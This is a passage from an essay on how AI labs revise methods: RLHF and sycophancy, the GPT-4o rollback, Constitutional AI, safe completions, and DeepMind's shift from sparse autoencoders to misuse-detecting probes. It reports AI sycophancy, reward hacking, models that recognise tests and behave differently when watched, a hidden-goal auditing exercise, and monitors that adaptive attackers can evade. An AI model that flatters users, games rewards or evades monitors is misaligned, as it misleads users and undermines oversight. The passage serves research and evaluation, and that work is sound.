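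P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted chance that the labeler picks the higher-scoring answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if they are one point apart, and 88% if they are two points apart. For each comparison, the training software calculates a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. It then adjusts the network to lower the average loss. If the reward model gave an answer a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31 if the labeler picked that answer and 1.31 if the labeler picked the other one.

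In the last step, the lab uses reinforcement learning to make the assistant write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. For a prompt x and an answer y, the software maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the current model's probability of giving that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before this training step. If training has made an answer ten times more likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the answer's score by 0.23 points. Without the penalty, the model would tend to move toward odd answers that the reward model scores too highly because labelers never compared any like them.

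### From video games to chat assistants

The method came out of research on Atari games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI and DeepMind showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better performance. A typical choice took three to five seconds, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the program did, and a reward model trained on their choices scored the rest. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a backflip, for which nobody knew how to write a reward by hand. The researchers also found that collecting comparisons throughout training stopped the program from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

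OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000. Labelers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

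The team also tested InstructGPT against alternatives. It won 73% of comparisons against a model of the same size trained only on the sample answers, 71% against GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, and 78% and 79% against two versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public collections of language tasks. RLHF therefore had, from the start, the comparison needed to answer the first of the five questions.

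That comparison somewhat favored RLHF, because the main measure was labelers' preferences, which RLHF optimizes. Labelers who had produced no training data gave similar results, so InstructGPT had not just learned the tastes of 40 people. The prompt for GPT-3 came from a contest in which two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good one, which is very little effort compared with 33,000 ranked prompts. Still, it's hard to believe that more hours of prompt-writing would have closed a gap that large.

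The safety gains were smaller. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of answers that should have used only the text supplied, against 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but did no better on two tests of social bias. Its scores also fell on some standard benchmarks, a loss researchers call an alignment tax, although the team recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in.

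A month later, Anthropic reported that RLHF could improve the performance of large models instead of reducing it. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and updated the reward model and the assistant about once a week. Two of them, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had also worked on the 2017 paper, so the method had moved between companies with its inventors. RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard language tests, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on questions given without worked examples. It also made models already trained on code better at programming. The team concluded that there was "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment."

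Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) lasted largely because it made the product better. Many safeguards have drawbacks for a lab, such as extra computing or annoyed customers, but even a lab that cared nothing about safety would have kept RLHF. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of how safe it makes a model.

### Where people and reward models go wrong

The assistant is trained to score well on a reward model, which only estimates what people like. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the score without improving the answers. The Anthropic team looked for this by splitting its comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. It then trained assistants against the first reward model and checked them with the second. The two scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model's scores were higher than the second's,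 so the assistant was partly learning the quirks of one reward model.

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them when they are wrong. It is harder to catch because the raters can be at fault. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

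To see whether the training data was responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had chosen. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. More truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

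In another experiment, the user stated one of 266 misconceptions, and the researchers compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the user. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. These figures are closer to a worst case than to everyday use, because each agreeing answer was the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

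A mild bias in the labels can become a strong one in the assistant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why. If the last step of RLHF works perfectly, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point above correction. With β = 1, the trained model agrees 40% of the time. If the lab halves β, it agrees 65% of the time. The same training reduces sycophancy when correction gets the higher score. If agreement scores one point below correction and β = 1, the trained model agrees 8% of the time.

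Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They took questions where the user pushed for a wrong answer and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on 30 to 40% of the questions. When the team selected the highest-scoring of many answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

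The bias toward agreeable answers also depends on who does the rating. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in a dataset of raters from five countries. It was often largest when the user was right and agreeing was correct. The datasets differed most when the user made an invalid moral or personal claim. Chatbot Arena voters then favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the international raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

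This is compatible with the findings of Sharma and colleagues, who also saw only a modest effect in the data. But if some groups of raters reward flattery and others don't, a lab should conclude that the cheaper remedy is to choose raters more carefully. A lab that keeps RLHF therefore isn't necessarily ignoring the evidence.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, about eighteen months after Sharma and colleagues' results became public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), written within days of the decision to release the update, is an unusually full account of a bad release decision.

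The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Despite the testers' unease, it released the model because the results from the tests and the user trial were good.

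OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and finished it the next day. The new model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and includes a section against sycophancy.

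The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. It relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. If people like being flattered, a more flattering model will score better on both. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts when they give a thumbs-up, whereas the labelers for InstructGPT mostly rated answers to prompts that customers had written.

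Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and planned to give testers' impressions more weight and let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, OpenAI also promised to refine its "core training techniques", but gave little detail.

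OpenAI's response mostly fits the kind of search that Cyert and March described, which is triggered by a failure and limited to options close to the old solution. OpenAI did little about a known risk while the model was meeting its targets, and acted within days once users complained. It first changed the system prompt, which is about as close to the symptom as a fix can be, then restored the previous model, then added checks. Nothing in either statement suggests that it considered giving up human preferences as a training signal, and it still described thumbs-up data as often useful. Anthropic has also started with the nearest fix. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. The company had largely dealt with this through the system prompt, and left the change in training for future releases.

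Searching nearby was probably right in OpenAI's case, though. The company suspected a specific cause and had an earlier version without the problem, so it had little reason to redesign its training. It did less well before the release. Its researchers had sycophancy on their agenda, but the people running release tests did not, which is close to a "decision by oversight" in the garbage can model.

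### Replacing the human judge one part at a time

Long before this episode, both labs had started to take people out of one part of the process, the judging of harm.

Anthropic was the first to change its method, because crowdworkers had rewarded its 2022 assistant for evasive answers to harmful requests. The assistant learned to dodge controversial questions and sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of the conversation. Eight months later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) described a method that replaced the human judgments of harm with AI judgments based on about ten written principles. The model first answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer against one of the principles, and rewrites it. The lab fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. Then an AI model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices train a reward model, as human choices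 would in RLHF. People still compare answers for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers found the new models less harmful than RLHF models that were equally helpful. But Anthropic had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless, and had trained the RLHF models on older labels that rewarded evasion. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better instructions rather than from the AI judge. A fairer baseline would have been RLHF with human labels collected under the new instructions. Collecting those labels would have taken time, and saving that time was one of the stated reasons for the method.

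OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes a different approach for reasoning models, which produce a chain of thought. The company teaches these models the text of its safety policies. It first trains a model to be helpful, without safety data. It then gives the model prompts together with the relevant policy and records its reasoning and answers. It fine-tunes the model on these records with the policy removed, so that the model learns to recall the policy unaided. Finally, it applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the policies. The process needs no human-written or human-labelled answers.

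The company reported that o1, trained this way, did much better than GPT-4o on safety tests, both at resisting attacks and at answering harmless questions. But o1 could also reason at length before answering, which GPT-4o could not. The comparison therefore shows that the combination worked, but not how much of the gain came from teaching o1 the policies.

OpenAI ran a better test of its next change, a new way of training models to handle potentially harmful requests. Its models had learned to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of how this fails. The model o3 gave full instructions for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request sounded technical, but refused a blunter request for the same facts. The new method, which OpenAI built into GPT-5, bases the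 reward on the answer instead. One reward model scores the answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. In an invented example, a dangerous answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.1 earns 0.09, and a curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.10. A safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.60, so the model learns to give the overview.

The team trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in this part of the training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Three to five outside reviewers judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

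| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Smaller model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled comparison shows a clear gain in helpfulness at about the same level of safety. An automatic grader scored responses to about 9,000 prompts. Safety improved on requests that could serve either good or bad ends, but was slightly worse on openly malicious ones. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but this increase makes the method look better than it is, because the scale gives a plain refusal the lowest score by definition.

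The new models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On prompts about biological dangers, the grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

### What human preferences still do in 2026

Human preferences remain part of training, but outsiders can't tell how large a part. In its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said its reward signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Only the last of these is by definition a human preference, and OpenAI did not publish how much weight each one gets.

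The 2026 documents give less detail about method. Anthropic still covers crowd workers in the training section of its Claude Opus 5 system card, so paid human work has not disappeared. Its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes the aim of post-training in one sentence. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes better alignment to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. People, AI models or automatic checks could be doing that grading. OpenAI's summary of training content, which the EU requires, is no more precise. It lists "synthetic data, and human-generated text" among much else.

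The name "RLHF" is still in use, though much of the method has changed. In 2017, it meant that people's choices were the only guide to what the program should do. By 2023, the reward model for Claude 2 combined human judgments of helpfulness with AI judgments of harm, and Sharma and colleagues still counted Claude 2 among the assistants trained on human feedback. That was accurate, but a reader could easily have assumed that people had judged everything. The procedure of sampling answers, scoring them and training the model toward high scores is the part that has most clearly lasted. The source of the scores has changed several times, so the term's long use is poor evidence that human raters are good judges of safety.

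### Is it a competency trap?

RLHF looks like it could be a competency trap, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have years of experience, data and tools for it. But a competency trap requires too little practice with the alternatives, and both labs have had plenty of that on safety. Anthropic replaced its human judgments of harm within eight months of describing their results. OpenAI moved from refusals to safe completions and supported the change with a controlled test.

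A simpler explanation is that labs still train on human preferences where no other method has clearly done better. Labs can check answers in mathematics and code automatically, and they can write down rules about harm and have a model apply them. Neither method works well for open-ended writing and brainstorming, which made up about 57% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues studied in 2022. For these tasks, whether people like the answer is a large part of what the lab wants to know.

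AI judges are the obvious alternative to human raters there too, but the evidence on them is mixed. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human feedback, because the sycophancy they study originates in people's preferences. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI judges can also introduce sycophancy. They picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour flattery, and trained a small model with scoring instructions that either emphasized or suppressed them. Emphasizing the values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. The team chose those values to produce the effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it, so the study shows that AI judges can cause the problem, not that they typically do. That possibility is enough to make a lab's reluctance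 to drop human raters look reasonable.

The trap could still explain why labs have kept the outer procedure. Every replacement described above kept reinforcement learning against a learned score, and Constitutional AI even starts from a model that has already been through RLHF for helpfulness. Staff could reuse almost everything they knew, so these alternatives did not have to go through a long run of poor early results. A method without the scoring and reinforcement learning would not have that advantage. Ouyang and colleagues tested some simpler methods of that kind in 2022 and found them worse, but models have changed a great deal since then, and the later comparisons all varied one part of the procedure while keeping the rest. To rule out the trap, a lab would have to build a full assistant some other way and give its team enough time to get good at that method before comparing the two.

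## Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025 the team reported that a much simpler tool had outperformed SAEs on a practical task, and that it was cutting back its work on them. Labs rarely publish such a decision with the experiment behind it. Anthropic's researchers knew of the same studies and kept investing in SAEs, so this case also allows a comparison between labs, which the RLHF case did not.

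### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it revises at every layer. Single numbers are hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, disputes this view.

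An SAE is a small extra network that tries to unpack the concepts. It converts the activations x into a list of feature strengths f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The SAE learns the values in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The list f is usually much longer than x, so that each concept can have a feature of its own. In the standard early version, training minimizes

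‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time. For example, one description of an activation might use three features with strengths 2, 1 and 1 and leave an error of 0.5, while another uses twenty features of strength 0.5 and leaves an error of 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the short description has a loss of 0.9 and the long one has a loss of 1.1, so training favours the short one. With λ = 0.01, the losses are 0.54 and 0.20, so training favours the long one.

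An SAE is trained without labelled concepts, and researchers work out what each feature means afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it. With a linear probe, researchers first choose a property, such as harmful intent. They then collect examples with and without it and fit a single weighted sum of the activations, w·x + b, that separates the two groups. The probe takes very little compute, but it can only detect a property that someone has already labelled.

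### Why interpretability teams invested in SAEs

If SAEs worked well enough, researchers could read any activation as a short list of concepts. Some also hoped to list everything a model represents and check the list for dangerous goals. Early results were encouraging. Anthropic found readable features in a small model in 2023, then extracted them from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*). In April 2024, it reported that its interpretability team had 17 people, after hiring ten during 2023, and that it expected the team to keep growing (Anthropic, 2024). Google DeepMind trained a large set of SAEs for its open Gemma models and released them as Gemma Scope.

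Researchers already knew that SAEs had serious weaknesses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction of them usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality," but guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

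The team had only reconstruction error and sparsity to aim at, and it kept finding designs that improved the trade-off between them. In bounded-rationality terms, a team whose metrics improve every few months never falls below its target, so it has no reason to look for another approach. The team later said it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could do what it wanted.

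### The test of March 2025

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a task that people outside interpretability care about and on which SAEs might outperform other methods. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike any in the training data. They predicted that a classifier built on a few readable SAE features would not rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe.

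The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. The team attached jailbreaks (texts meant to trick a model into complying) to some of the harmful requests, and placed some alarming texts inside harmless tasks, such as counting their words. The out-of-distribution set used prompts from other sources, two jailbreaks that the classifiers had not been trained on, and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. All the classifiers took activations from the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 as input.

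The linear probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used only one SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features could, and they also handled new prompts of the familiar kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

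The team then checked whether its setup had put the SAEs at a disadvantage. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on general text rather than conversations, so the team trained new ones on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Several further variations made no clear difference.

In another experiment, the team trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x. Performance fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with fine-tuned ones. The SAEs had apparently lost some of the information that the probes needed to generalize.

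SAEs were useful for debugging. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this clue and similar ones from the data, which presumably improved the linear probe too. The published scores therefore somewhat understate what SAEs contributed, although the team thought it could have found the same flaws by other means.

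### Why the team cut back

Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening "but not enough to pivot on their own." Three outside groups had found negative results at about the same time on other kinds of probing, on making models forget information, and on steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations). Most of the successes that included a baseline comparison came from narrow or artificial tasks. The team argued that if SAEs were a big advance, good uses should not be so hard to find.

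Google DeepMind concluded that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were unlikely to transform interpretability, and speculated that the field had "somewhat over invested" in them. It stopped prioritizing fundamental SAE research but said it would keep using SAEs, especially to explore mysterious failures, and might return to the research if someone made progress on their main flaws. This was a smaller change than dropping the technique. The reasons for it concerned how much effort SAEs deserved, which is a harder question than whether they work.

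### Whether the task was fair

Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, thought the experiment tested the wrong claim. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, he argued, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalize any better than one that used everything. He therefore saw the result more as evidence against the idea that simple classifiers generalize better than as evidence about the quality of SAEs. He would have preferred a test in which people look at the features and choose which ones the classifier may use, since that makes use of people's ability to interpret them.

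The team partly agreed, writing that in hindsight it was "a lot more confused" about whether even an ideal SAE should win. But one researcher told Marks he would have been happy if the SAE probes had come close. A large gap suggested that the SAEs had missed the relevant concept, or that harmful intent is not a single concept inside the model. Either way, you would not want to use those SAEs to find harmful intent.

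The test was also too easy to show whether SAE probes could beat the linear probe, which scored 0.999. A harder task might have ranked the methods differently, and later work on Gemini showed that simple linear probes do fail on harder tasks. Even so, the SAE probes did badly on a task that the linear probe handled easily with much less compute.

Marks also pointed out that a linear probe used only as a classifier doesn't help anyone understand the model, so its success should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole. By the end of the year, the team had moved much closer to this view.

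### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, applied the lesson from SAEs to the team's whole programme. The team dropped near-complete reverse-engineering of models as its guiding aim. It now wants each project to have a "North Star," a goal that matters for the safety of very advanced AI, and a proxy task that measures progress toward that goal on today's models. It also wants researchers to try the simplest methods first, including asking the model or reading its chain of thought, and to build something new only if those fail. The team called its failure to work this way in 2024 a significant tactical error.

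Its main example came from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0% because it had become good at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, although a year earlier the Google DeepMind team would have predicted that they would make this sort of steering easier. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the same example to argue for judging methods by objective tasks.

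Google DeepMind announced Gemma Scope 2, another collection of SAEs, on 22 December 2025, three weeks after publishing this plan. Smith and Nanda also jointly supervised a project that used SAEs. This could be inertia, since a large release takes months to prepare and work may have started well before the plan appeared. It also fits what the team said in March. Training SAEs takes a lot of compute but using them afterwards takes little, so a lab that doubts their value can still share them and let others look for uses.

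The new policy could leave researchers too little time to explore. The team advises them to spend about two weeks following their curiosity and then look for a proxy task that confirms what they found. If they can't find one, they should usually move on. In the invented example in the section on the three theories, the better technique overtook the established one only at its fifth use, and a rule like this could have stopped the work before then. The most valuable discoveries may also be those whose use nobody can predict.

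Google DeepMind conceded that this might be true, and that its members disagreed about how much undirected research to do. It wants some researchers in the field to continue such work, but thinks they already do too much of it because they enjoy it, and that they persist too long more often than they give up too early. The two weeks are also meant as a checkpoint, after which a team can decide to continue. The team was not hasty with SAEs, which it had worked on for about a year before the test.

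Cammarata's essay bears directly on this dispute. After many months of studying individual neurons, he concluded that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic image model behind much of the early evidence. He reports that with some ordinary improvements to that model's design, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret, and he now thinks most neurons in language models are readable too. If he is right, SAEs were built to untangle something that was never very tangled, and it took long, curiosity-driven work to discover this. But he works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, so researchers elsewhere were still exploring after Google DeepMind's team had turned to other things. Nanda disputes his conclusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026).

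The team's 2026 updates follow the new plan, focusing on models' behaviour and training rather than on designing better SAEs. Joshua Engels and his colleagues built very simple AI agents that find differences in behaviour between models. They also traced many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to fine-tuning on sample answers, and looked at filtering the fine-tuning data.

### From baseline to product

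Smith and colleagues had included the linear probe in the March 2025 experiment only for comparison. They were surprised by how well it did, and suggested that probes could be a cheap way to monitor frontier models. Ten months later, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings had informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. Several researchers had worked on both projects.

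Turning the experimental probes into a product took considerable work. The probes are meant to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, which resemble the everyday questions of programmers and security staff. Some prompts contain whole code repositories and run to about 900,000 tokens. The simplest linear probe averages its score over every token, so a harmful request of 300 tokens in a prompt that long supplies only one in 3,000 of the scores being averaged. Taking the highest score instead, after some smoothing, detects the request but also raises many false alarms, because a long prompt has many tokens that could trigger one. The team chose a design that computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages.

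| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed AI-written jailbreaks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest smoothed score | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
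| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error in the last column also covers four other sets of prompts. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The selected probe can therefore miss 42% of the AI-written jailbreaks and still get a good overall score. A lab more worried about missed attacks than about false alarms would choose different weights, and perhaps a different probe.

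Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap to run. The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job, because Gemini has already computed the activations. The probe can also decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on 8% of prompts gave a lower error than either classifier alone, and a combination could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars were wide.

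Kramár and colleagues say little about the deployment, such as which design Google uses or how much traffic it covers. They acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. None of the 16 classifiers in their main comparison used an SAE. Leaving SAEs out was reasonable after the March result, but it meant the team could not learn whether SAE probes would do better on a harder task, where plain linear probes had failed.

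Probes have continued to improve elsewhere. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe at Reflection AI that updates a running memory as it reads each token. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model reading the text. Labs have been slow to adopt probes, they write, because probes on their own have usually been less accurate than language models, often can't show where in a conversation the harm occurs, and need special engineering to run alongside a model.

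### Why Anthropic kept investing

Ignorance of the literature can't explain Anthropic's choice. For a list of SAEs' flaws, Smith and colleagues refer readers to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025). That review had contributors from both labs, including Nanda and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey.

Anthropic's researchers, however, found a small advantage for SAE probes in a test on detecting misuse of biology. Smith and colleagues thought this might be because the signs of misuse were spread throughout the prompt, while in their own task the model gathered the information near the end. They also expected that a better probe without an SAE would have done as well. This small, disputed advantage was a weak reason to continue a research programme.

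A better reason came from an exercise Anthropic published in the same month as Google DeepMind's negative results. Anthropic researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and SAEs helped colleagues who did not know the goal to discover it. A linear probe would have been little use at the start, because nobody can label examples of a goal they haven't thought of. But these colleagues also had a dataset that included some of the suspicious documents used to train the model, and Marks, who worked on the exercise, later acknowledged that semantic search (searching text by meaning) was a good baseline. Google DeepMind praised the work but doubted that the approach would succeed on a real hidden goal.

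The two labs' favourite examples therefore differ in whether labelled data exist. Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from problems where researchers can't collect data that isolate the thought they are worried about. For instance, it may be hard to tell whether a model is giving the answer it believes or the answer it thinks people believe. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such problems would arise often if a lab put serious effort into collecting the data. So the disagreement is partly about what future problems will look like, which experiments on current models can't fully settle.

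Anthropic had also committed publicly to interpretability. In an April 2025 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the work urgent and set a goal of being able to detect most problems in models reliably by 2027. Sunk investment may well have made Anthropic more patient, since a company that has hired a large team and announced a date would find it awkward to cut back. But Google DeepMind retreated despite having also invested heavily in SAEs. And if Anthropic had been defending its investment in SAEs, it would be expected to have kept them at the centre of its work, which it did not.

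Anthropic has increasingly used tools other than SAEs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that replaces the SAE's list of features with ordinary language. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used this method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, where it revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Subhash Kantamneni, who helped lead the project, had earlier led one of the negative studies of SAEs that Google DeepMind cited. He looks like one of March's newcomers, who bring in new methods, though Anthropic may have hired him because it already shared his doubts.

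Anthropic still does some work on SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June include a project on them from its fellows programme. The October update concerns the Jacobian lens, a different tool for reading the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had improved this lens in *Circuits Updates*.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team had changed its priorities substantially over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning. Google DeepMind had recommended a similar approach a year earlier. Lindsey attributes the change to recent incidents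 of misbehaviour and to newer models doing more of their thinking without writing it down. His team may also have been partly imitating Google DeepMind, but Google DeepMind had itself cited the team's work on Sonnet 4.5 as an example to follow, so any influence went in both directions.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic's different goals explain their split over sparse autoencoders (SAEs) better than differences in evidence or sunk investment. In 2025 Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs beat simple tools on tasks it could already define, while Anthropic cared more about finding things it had not thought to look for. As both labs' models began to misbehave in more interesting ways, it became easier to pursue both goals on the same problems.

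### The five questions

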